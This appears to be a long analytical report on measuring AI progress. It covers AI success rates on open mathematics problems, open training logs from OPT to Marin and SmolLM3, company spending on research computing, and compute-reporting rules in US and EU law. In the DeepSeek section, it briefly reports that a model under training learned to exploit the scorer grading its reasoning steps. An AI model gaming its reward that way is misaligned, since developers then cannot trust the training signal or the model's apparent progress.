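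These repeats also show that Astra's chance of success varies by problem, rather than being 3% on each. It settled two problems every time. It failed every time on 56 others, which Adamczewski and Bloom tried two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. Results were mixed on three conjectures: Astra disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts and proved each of the other two in one of three. For most of the list, a few more attempts at similar cost would probably not have helped.

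With the extra attempts included, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, and the computing for all attempts cost more than $220,000. The cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five, cost about $1,600 in total. A developer that priced its results as OpenAI priced the ten advances could truthfully report that sum for five significant theorems, although the whole effort had cost about 140 times as much. The benchmark run was better value than the later attempts, at roughly $10,000 per solution, compared with $44,000 for the project as a whole.

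The scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model has to translate its argument into Lean as well as find it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model's proof resolving another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to build up a deep earlier result from scratch. This extra work, rather than selection, may explain some of the gap between the 3% score and OpenAI's ten successes.

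### The October manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released far more mathematics, and this time it disclosed how many problems the model had attempted. It published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 families of results, a rate of about 9%.

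The 372 include partial progress. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems given. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Even if each had counted as a separate result, removing all three would barely change the overall rate.

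OpenAI said each result took on average about three hours of the computing behind ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. As in August, the average excludes failures. If each failed attempt cost the same as a successful one, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 results, and up to $17,000 for each full solution.

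OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. This makes heavy human guidance unlikely, but it doesn't show how many times OpenAI gave the model the same problem. The company published the prompts for only ten results. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians, whose advice OpenAI said it had drawn on, had asked AI laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A laboratory could fully comply with that request without revealing anything about the problems its model failed to solve.

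### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Effort | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January 2026 | Open problems, chiefly Erdős's | Not stated by Tao | 1–2% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI on First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 thought correct | 50% or more |
| OpenAI's ten advances, August 2026 | Undisclosed (rumoured 500) | 10 announced | Unknown (2% if the rumour is right) |
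| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, each of four other models | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI's October release, any progress | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |

Difficulty explains the largest gap in the table. First Proof's contributors had already found short proofs of their problems, so all of them were solvable, whereas nobody knows which of Erdős's open problems have a proof within reach. The January database included many Erdős problems that few mathematicians had ever worked on, while Bloom chose the tenth he considered hardest and most interesting. Astra's 3% was therefore on much harder problems than Tao's 1–2%, and the small difference between the two rates understates how much AI improved in those eight months.

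The rates also depend on the budget and on what counts as success. Astra's score rises from 3% to 7% if repeated and more expensive attempts count. OpenAI's October figure falls from 9% to 6% if partial progress is excluded, and FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for partial progress. The October model could write its proofs in ordinary prose, and Leech and colleagues put the share that came with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

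A developer can also change its success rate by changing which problems it counts. If OpenAI had left out 2,000 problems that it thought hopeless, the same model with the same proofs would have had a rate of 19%. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with one of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A gap that wide is more likely to come from a different choice of problems than from a weaker model, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. A denominator that the company announces along with its results is much better than none, though it is weaker evidence than Bloom's list, which he had fixed before anyone knew which problems would be solved.

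### Low rates and famous theorems

More than 90% of the problems OpenAI supplied in October yielded nothing publishable, but the rest included some of the most important mathematics in decades. One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part equals 1/2. Mathematicians had not been able to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width on either side of that line, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Another paper proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution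 in fractions.

Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced three further results on October 26, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

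These successes are enough to show that AI can prove such theorems, however many other attempts failed. A correct proof stays correct regardless of the failures, whereas the best of Meta's 27 test scores could be high partly because of lucky votes. The successes also show that a forecaster who had said no AI would settle a famous open problem by 2030 was wrong.

Failures matter for planning. A mathematician trying to settle a particular conjecture needs to know how often the model succeeds on similar problems, and a funding body needs to know what a solution costs, including the unsuccessful attempts. Neither can be calculated from large totals alone. OpenAI's effort on Navier–Stokes cost millions of dollars in computing, according to TechSpot, while the average October result took a few hours of a commercial service. Neither figure shows how likely the same spending would be to solve the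 next famous problem.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same difficulty in judging people's skill. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) writes that Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but cannot tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power. Separating these would require knowing how often other mathematicians had failed with the same model and budget.

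Measuring progress requires comparing results on the same problems at two dates. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems between them had solved 17 of the 68 problems on his list by October 29, and credits OpenAI's October release with many of them. The 17 combine different systems, budgets and numbers of attempts, and may include work by humans, so they don't measure any one model's performance. They do show that the October release solved at most a quarter of a list that OpenAI did not choose, and outsiders can see which 51 problems were still open.

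## Projects that published their failures: open training logs from OPT to Marin

Bloom's list of conjectures lets outsiders see what AI has failed to solve. A few developers have been similarly open about training, publishing the crashes, bugs and dead ends along with the finished model. Their logs show that a lot goes wrong even in runs that end well, so a rumour of trouble at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that a run has failed.

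### Meta's OPT logbook

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, between November 2021 and January 2022. It wanted to match OpenAI's GPT-3 and give researchers access to the result. It also released its on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explained that the company did this so that others could build on the work and see how much computing and human effort it had taken.

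Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced them to restart the training run by hand at least 35 times in two months. They estimate that it restarted automatically another 70 times or more. Together, that is roughly one restart every 14 hours. The run used 992 chips, or about 124 machines if each held eight, and the team replaced more than 100 machines.

The training was also unstable. When the loss began to diverge, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. At one point they tried a simpler optimiser (the rule for turning errors into changes to the model), saw progress stall and switched back. In his notes, *OPT-175B*, Lockwood estimates the run made progress only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share was probably higher, because he assumes the chips always ran at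 the best speed Meta reported.

Yet OPT-175B came out much as planned. Its average score across 14 tasks followed GPT-3's, and it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them. If a reporter had obtained the logbook in December 2021 and written an accurate story about the run's constant trouble, readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

### BLOOM and the 104-billion-parameter trial

BigScience, a research workshop launched by Hugging Face, also trained an open counterpart to GPT-3, called BLOOM. It first spent several months on a model with 104 billion parameters whose loss kept diverging. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls that attempt "a complete failure" and blames FP16, a compact number format that cannot hold anything above about 65,500, so even 256 times 256 is too large. For BLOOM, BigScience switched to BF16, which is the same size but gives up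 precision for a far larger range. The 176-billion-parameter model trained relatively smoothly on 384 chips from March to July 2022.

*Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, an engineering guide that draws on the same trials, emphasises a different fault. The model's random starting values were much too large, and the team couldn't get past the first few thousand steps until it reduced them. Both explanations can be true, but BLOOM differed from the trial in several ways at once, so even a public log doesn't show how much each change contributed.

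"Failure" is also a harsh word for this trial. According to BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, the team made the model's network unusually wide to learn how to deal with unstable training. BigScience soon trained a larger model, but an outsider who had heard only that it could not train a 104-billion-parameter one would have had good reason to doubt that it could do so.

### Marin's open experiments

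Marin, an open project led by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, posts experiments publicly before they run. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of them to a public discussion, a log and a short conclusion. Some of the conclusions are lukewarm, such as "seems not harmful" for one proposed change.

In its retrospective on an 8-billion-parameter model, Marin divides the training run into five phases and admits that it planned none of them. The team used outdated settings for how the model tracks word order for the first 2.7 trillion tokens. It also set up a running average of the model's weights backwards, which made some early evaluations useless.

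Other entries describe ideas that sounded good but didn't work. Adding more "high-quality" text, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, made the model better at predicting similar text but worse at general tasks. The team thinks such sources contain too few examples in question-and-answer form.

In a side experiment, the loss crept upwards as the team lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, when it should have kept falling. Neither resetting the optimiser nor removing a standard penalty on large weights helped. The engineers then tracked the size of each part of the network and found that the output layer's weights were growing out of control. Adding a small penalty on the model's output scores (logits) fixed the problem. The finished model averaged 66.6 on 19 benchmarks, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, although Marin warns that questions from many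 of these tests had leaked into the training data of both.

### The 32B run, step by step

Marin then scaled the same recipe to 32 billion parameters. For about 70,000 steps the loss fell as expected, but with many more spikes than in the smaller model. After Liang posted the curve, some outsiders said the run was doomed and others said it looked acceptable. The loss recovered quickly after each spike, so the team kept going and added instrumentation to find the cause.

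The measurements showed that an unusually large change to the model's weights came before every spike. According to Marin's retrospective on the model, the engineers tried to limit such changes. At step 56,400 they tightened an existing cap on the gradient, which guides the direction of each change. At about step 72,200 they capped the changes themselves and set the software to skip abnormal steps. These measures reduced the spikes but didn't stop them, and the team accidentally switched one measure off for a few thousand steps.

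Around step 80,000, the loss jumped in what the team called the "Bad Spike" in its log at the time. The jump was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss did not return to its earlier level. The engineers went back to the copy of the model saved at step 80,000 and rebuilt the optimiser's records, which steadied the run for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They then tried Muon, a newer optimiser, which looked promising until the loss began to climb.

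By now the team suspected that the network's design was causing the spikes. The attention mechanism, which lets a model relate one word to others, compares vectors called queries and keys. If these grow very large, training can become unstable. A technique called QK-Norm rescales them before each comparison. The team added it to the partly trained model, and the loss jumped once, recovered and stopped spiking. The recovery took about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, but 6.5 billion according to Marin's earlier log.

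The team had known about QK-Norm from the start but left it out because the 8B model and a 70B trial run were stable without it. It blames its own "hubris" for the omission. The diagnosis isn't conclusive. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might also have prevented the spikes.

A second problem appeared in the final stage, when the team lowered the learning rate and added better data. The resulting model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The engineers discovered that an old cached file had added GSM8K's test questions to the training data. This lowered the score because the leaked copies used a different format from the test, and the model had learned to assign a low probability to the test's format. They also found that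 their shuffling method left similar documents together. They discarded the stage, fixed both faults and repeated it. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2.

Marin's final model was trained on 6.44 trillion tokens. The discarded stage used another 1.07 trillion, and the failed rescue attempts used about 0.02 trillion. Since each token takes about the same amount of computation to process, roughly one-seventh of the run's computation went into work the team threw away.

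### SmolLM3 and a bug that looked like a plateau

Hugging Face had a similar setback with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, but the loss curve showed no warning signs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes several early problems. Training slowed within hours because the storage system was removing parts of the dataset that the run still needed. It then kept stalling because the data-loading software built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, a fault that short tests had hardly revealed. Replacing that software made the loss noisier, so the team reshuffled the data and started again.

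Everything then ran smoothly for two days. At about one trillion tokens, however, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same point in its training. The engineers had already tested every change to the data and design, so they suspected the training software. Because SmolLM3 was too large for one chip, they had split each layer across two. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without this split, and the split version did consistently worse. Both chips had been using the same random seed, so the two halves of the network began with correlated weights. A small change to the code gave each chip its own seed.

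The team restarted from the beginning. By its accounting, the restart and debugging took 46,080 chip-hours, one-sixth of the 276,480 used for the main run.

SmolLM3's false start is the most useful case here for anyone interpreting a rumour about a frontier model. The model was almost twice the size of its predecessor but was performing about the same, which is what a scaling plateau would look like. Hugging Face found the real cause because it had saved copies of SmolLM2 to compare with and could run a controlled test. A team without these might have finished the run and concluded that the extra size had not helped. Insiders could then have reported in good faith that scaling had disappointed.

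### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 has a short section, "Unsuccessful Attempts", on two methods that many researchers had thought might be the key to reasoning models. In one, a second model scores each step of an answer, not just the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge automatically whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. The other was tree search, which had worked for the board game Go. Text has far more possible continuations than Go has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

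DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove either method unworkable, and it gave no figures for their cost. It was much less open about the reported failure to train R2.

### Which failures would change a forecast

| Kind of failure | Recorded examples | Cost | What it means for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | OPT's hundred or so restarts | Usually hours | Almost nothing |
| Unstable training | OPT's divergences, BigScience's 104B trial, Marin 32B's spikes | Days to months | A delay, or a lower limit on size if nobody finds a fix |
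| Bug | SmolLM3's shared seed, Marin 32B's leaked test and poor shuffling | About a sixth or a seventh of a run | Little once found; a false plateau if missed |
| Idea that did not help | Marin's "high-quality" text, DeepSeek's tree search | Mostly small experiments | A revision only if the forecast relied on the idea |

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that if each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have a failure every half hour. At that rate, OPT's 992 chips would have had a failure about every 50 hours, so Meta's actual failure rate was three or four times higher. Other clusters have failed less often. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports an average of four days between hardware failures for one Chinese model, with a longest uninterrupted stretch of 12 days.

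Many crashes don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of a 256-chip cluster, the figure was 73%. Crashes are still a large part of the work in 2026. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside about an hour for keeping a run going and half an hour for getting it started.

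None of these logs contains a technically sound run that ended with a loss clearly above its developers' prediction, the result that should change a forecast most. Most could not have, because the developers had not published a prediction. Marin has since published one before training, so everyone would have known if the run had fallen short. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reported in May that the team had announced an expected loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model had a lower loss.

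### What carries over to closed laboratories

The kinds of failure recorded in open training logs almost certainly occur at closed labs too. OpenAI's engineers described slow starts, rare crashes and an obscure software bug in pretraining GPT-4.5, problems similar to those in the OPT and SmolLM3 runs. Failure rates may differ, though, because scale can affect stability. Marin's recipe was stable at 8 billion parameters but broke down at 32 billion. By the same rule of thumb as for Behemoth, even Marin 32B took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of the rough estimate for GPT-4.5.

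Differences in staff and in how new the work is could raise or lower the rates. On most days one person kept the Marin 32B run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). A frontier laboratory has specialists who might have caught a leaked test file or a backwards average sooner. But it also trains on new hardware at sizes nobody has tried, so it has no earlier recipe to copy. OPT's developers, by contrast, largely reused GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of instability.

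The open projects also had different reasons for discussing their failures. They aimed to teach others and had no investors to reassure about the next model. Much of their computing was donated. The French state provided it for BLOOM, and Google provided Marin's chips, then used the model on its blog to show what outsiders could build with them. A setback that the team overcomes is good publicity for such a sponsor.

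The open record seems to have survivorship bias too. OPT, BLOOM, both Marin models and SmolLM3 were all released, and the 104B trial is well known partly because BLOOM succeeded afterwards. A team that ran out of money halfway would have had less reason to write a polished retrospective. The share of open runs that ended well is therefore weak evidence of how often frontier runs do.

The logs are more useful for judging leaks. If nine in ten successful runs and all failed runs have serious crashes or instability, learning of such trouble should raise an estimated 50% chance of failure to only about 53%. A report that the finished model fell short deserves more weight, and would deserve still more if outsiders knew that the developer had ruled out a bug.

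## What company accounts reveal about computing spent on unreleased work

Closed laboratories don't publish training logs as Marin does, but outsiders sometimes learn how much they spend on computing. If a company spends far more on research computing than its released models cost to train, the rest went into work that the public has mostly not seen. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes this comparison for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of their spending on research computing.

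### Subtracting the released models

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research computing from press reports about documents that the company had shown investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training computing and $1 billion for research computing, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing that year and $5 billion in total. This assumption has little effect on the final runs' share of the total, which would be about 12% without any spreading (a $4 billion total) and about 8% with three years ($6 billion). The documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

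The next step is to estimate what the final runs cost. If outsiders know roughly how many operations a run took, they can convert them to dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For most of the Chinese models, Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure for Nvidia's H800 chip. They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

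A training run of 10^24 operations, slightly smaller than Marin 32B, would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. At that utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs 1.12 million chip-hours. The cost would rise to $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, or fall to $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50.

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a chip utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix on their simulation. The lower range would make the same amount of reinforcement learning two or three times as expensive.

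Epoch had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster than about its operations, so it skipped the first part of the formula and estimated the chip-hours directly. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. For example, 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $375 million. That is more than three-quarters of the roughly $480 million that Epoch's estimate implies for all of OpenAI's final runs in the period.

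To combine the uncertainties for the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu drew values from their ranges 50,000 times. In each draw they used one price and one utilisation figure for all models, reasoning that both depend mainly on market conditions at the time. Drawing a separate price for each model would have let high and low guesses cancel out, making the result look more certain than it was.

### Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

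| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

Epoch could include MiniMax and Z.ai only because both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The accounts gave the cost of research computing, and because the companies also publish most of their models, outsiders could estimate how much went to final runs. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, so it pays a cloud provider for computing, which makes the cost easier to see. Z.ai owns some equipment that its figure leaves out, so its true share for final runs could be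 lower than 12.3%.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the research that led to them.

The spending totals are also uncertain. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research computing at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's total for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. It puts Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's twelve-month total for the previous half-year. The two analyses may count different costs. If the twelve-month totals are too low, final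 runs took an even smaller share than the table shows.

None of this changes the main finding that final runs are a minority of the spending. Even with every input for GPT-4.5 at the top of its range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's total. But final runs' share of spending differs from their share of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often while engineers fix a bug or wait for the next job. If OpenAI's other work used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, final runs that took 10% of the spending would have performed about 18% of the operations.

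### How much of the remainder was failure?

The remainder covers everything except the final runs of models released in the matching period. It includes small experiments that test how an idea scales, synthetic data generation, basic research, debugging and models the company never released. Denain and Wu matched each Chinese company's spending to models released about a quarter later, so the remainder also includes models that took longer to release, even if they were successful.

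The remaining $4.5 billion is therefore a very loose upper limit on what OpenAI spent on abandoned work in 2024. If OpenAI had wasted an amount equal to a sixth of the cost of its final runs, roughly the fraction wasted by the open SmolLM3 and Marin 32B projects, it would have lost $80 million, or less than 2% of that limit. An abandoned run at the half-billion dollars reported for Orion would have been about 11%. The accounts don't show which figure is closer to the truth, or whether both are too low.

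A large model that never went on sale may still have been useful. If SemiAnalysis was right that Claude 3.5 Opus helped to train a better Sonnet, Anthropic got something for the money, though outsiders using Epoch's method would put the cost of 3.5 Opus in the remainder. The same method counts GPT-4.5's run as a final one because the model was released, despite the product's short life. The remainder is therefore not an upper limit on what a company spent on disappointing models.

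The share of computing a company spends on final runs is also a poor measure of its success rate because companies behind the frontier can copy what already works, which should let them spend less on experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

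Nobody has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI's 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled that year, while the share used for research fell from a clear majority to about half. Research therefore still had much more capacity than in 2024. OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and Epoch says one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-sized training runs. OpenAI therefore had ample capacity for large runs that outsiders would never hear about.

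### What the Anthropic and SpaceX filings add

In March 2026 Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would let them extend the analysis. Anthropic's filing of October 26 gave its total costs in the kind of detail found in audited accounts. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Epoch's update based on the newer accounts, puts spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion.

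These totals are for "compute and infrastructure", but Epoch AI's method requires the research part alone, without the cost of answering customers' questions. For 2025, Epoch AI used a split from press reports of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If the same proportions had held in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have spent about $5.4 billion on research computing. But its revenue grew about fourteenfold between the two half-years, so the proportions may well have changed.

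The cost of the final runs is no easier to estimate. Kaplan said that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. With the inputs from the worked example, a run of that size would cost about $225 million, or $1.1 billion if it consisted entirely of reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation. Several such models could therefore account for a small part of the $5.4 billion or nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a list of its publications on the subject updated in late November, includes You's analysis but no new estimate of final runs as a share of research computing.

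Higher spending can also reflect higher prices rather than more research. Anthropic's third-quarter cost included $5 billion of short-term computing commitments at much higher prices than its multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). An outsider who priced Anthropic's final training runs at $2 an hour and subtracted them from the total would mistake some of the effect of those higher prices for hidden experiments.

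The risk factors, the part of a filing in which a company lists what could hurt investors, fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also told investors that its ability to train models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Both warnings concern what might happen, and an investor can't learn from either whether Anthropic has abandoned a model, or why.

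*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives ten main takeaways from a close reading of the filing, and none concerns an abandoned or delayed model. Because the filing is long, this is only weak evidence that it doesn't mention one. One takeaway does bear on the safety pauses, since Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay.

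Mowshowitz also gives a small example of readers misinterpreting silence. Some accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because the accounts in its filing stopped in June. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full statements, and the figures were public by early November. They showed slower growth, which Mowshowitz blames partly on customers' dislike of several recent Opus models. Accounts can indirectly reveal a disappointing model, but only if the company has tried to sell it.

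SpaceX's accounts became relevant when the company absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. The best-documented item in its prospectus for this purpose is a contract, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, under which its rival Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters. The contract helps outsiders check Anthropic's total bill, but it does not show how Anthropic uses the chips or whether SpaceX had spare capacity because its own training plans had changed.

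### When a failed model must be disclosed

American securities law does not require a company to report every failure. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by considering both its probability and the size of its effect. A company can keep even a material fact private unless a rule requires disclosure or its other statements would mislead investors without that fact. A warning that something "could" go wrong may be misleading if the company knows that it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a software flaw that had exposed users' data.

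Measured by cost alone, a failed run matters much more at a small company. A $225 million run equals about 2% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Hailuo 02 cost $18 million by Epoch's middle estimate, about a third of MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025. Losing a Grok run would matter less to SpaceX's investors than the same loss would to investors in a company that sells only AI, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

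A company's accounts don't show when it cancels a model. Dolphin Research, discussing MiniMax and Z.ai, explains that developers record training costs as a research expense when they incur them, whether or not the model is released. A company that shelves a model has therefore already booked the cost and has nothing left to write off. A manufacturer that abandons a half-built factory, by contrast, has to write off the asset, and investors can see the loss.

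A failed training run can be material even if it cost little, because of what it implies about later models. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. If the company knew that its models had stopped improving, a reasonable investor would want to know. Securities law is therefore more likely to lead to disclosure of a general plateau than of a single shelved model with a good replacement, so a listed developer's silence is better evidence against a plateau than against a shelved model. Anthropic's October filing was preliminary, so the company could still add to its disclosures before selling any shares.

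## Laws that require developers to report large training runs

Securities law gives a company much room to judge whether investors need to hear about a failed model. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, reduces that discretion. If developers must report every run above the threshold, and do so early, an authority learns about the disappointing runs as well as the successful ones. As of December 2026, the EU AI Act comes closest to this. The United States nearly adopted a broader rule in 2024 but then dropped it. American laws passed since then apply mainly when a developer releases a model or something goes wrong.

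### The American rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one (Section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to describe ongoing and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

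The Commerce Department first collected this information through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed making the reports quarterly. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have emailed the department on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. After its last large run, the company would have kept filing for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

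The six-month look-ahead was the rule's most useful feature for anyone interested in failures, because a company would usually have reported a run before it started, and so before it knew whether the model would be any good. The draft had a small gap. Suppose a company decided in late April on a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, began in May and gave up halfway through in early July. It had no such plan on April 15, and by July 15 it had used only 8 × 10^25 operations and no longer planned to use more, so on a literal reading it had nothing to report. But few companies could prepare so large a run that quickly.

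The draft also covered computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of the chips Denain and Wu used in their cost estimates. At 25% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold needs about 46 days for a run of 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore have compared the runs a company reported with the number its clusters had time for, and asked about any difference.

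The public would have seen none of this, because the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Commerce had not finalised its rule by November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents. It never finalised the rule.

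### The EU's duty to give notice before training ends

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the "systemic risk" category. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know a model's size before training ends. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total computing power before the large pretraining run begins.

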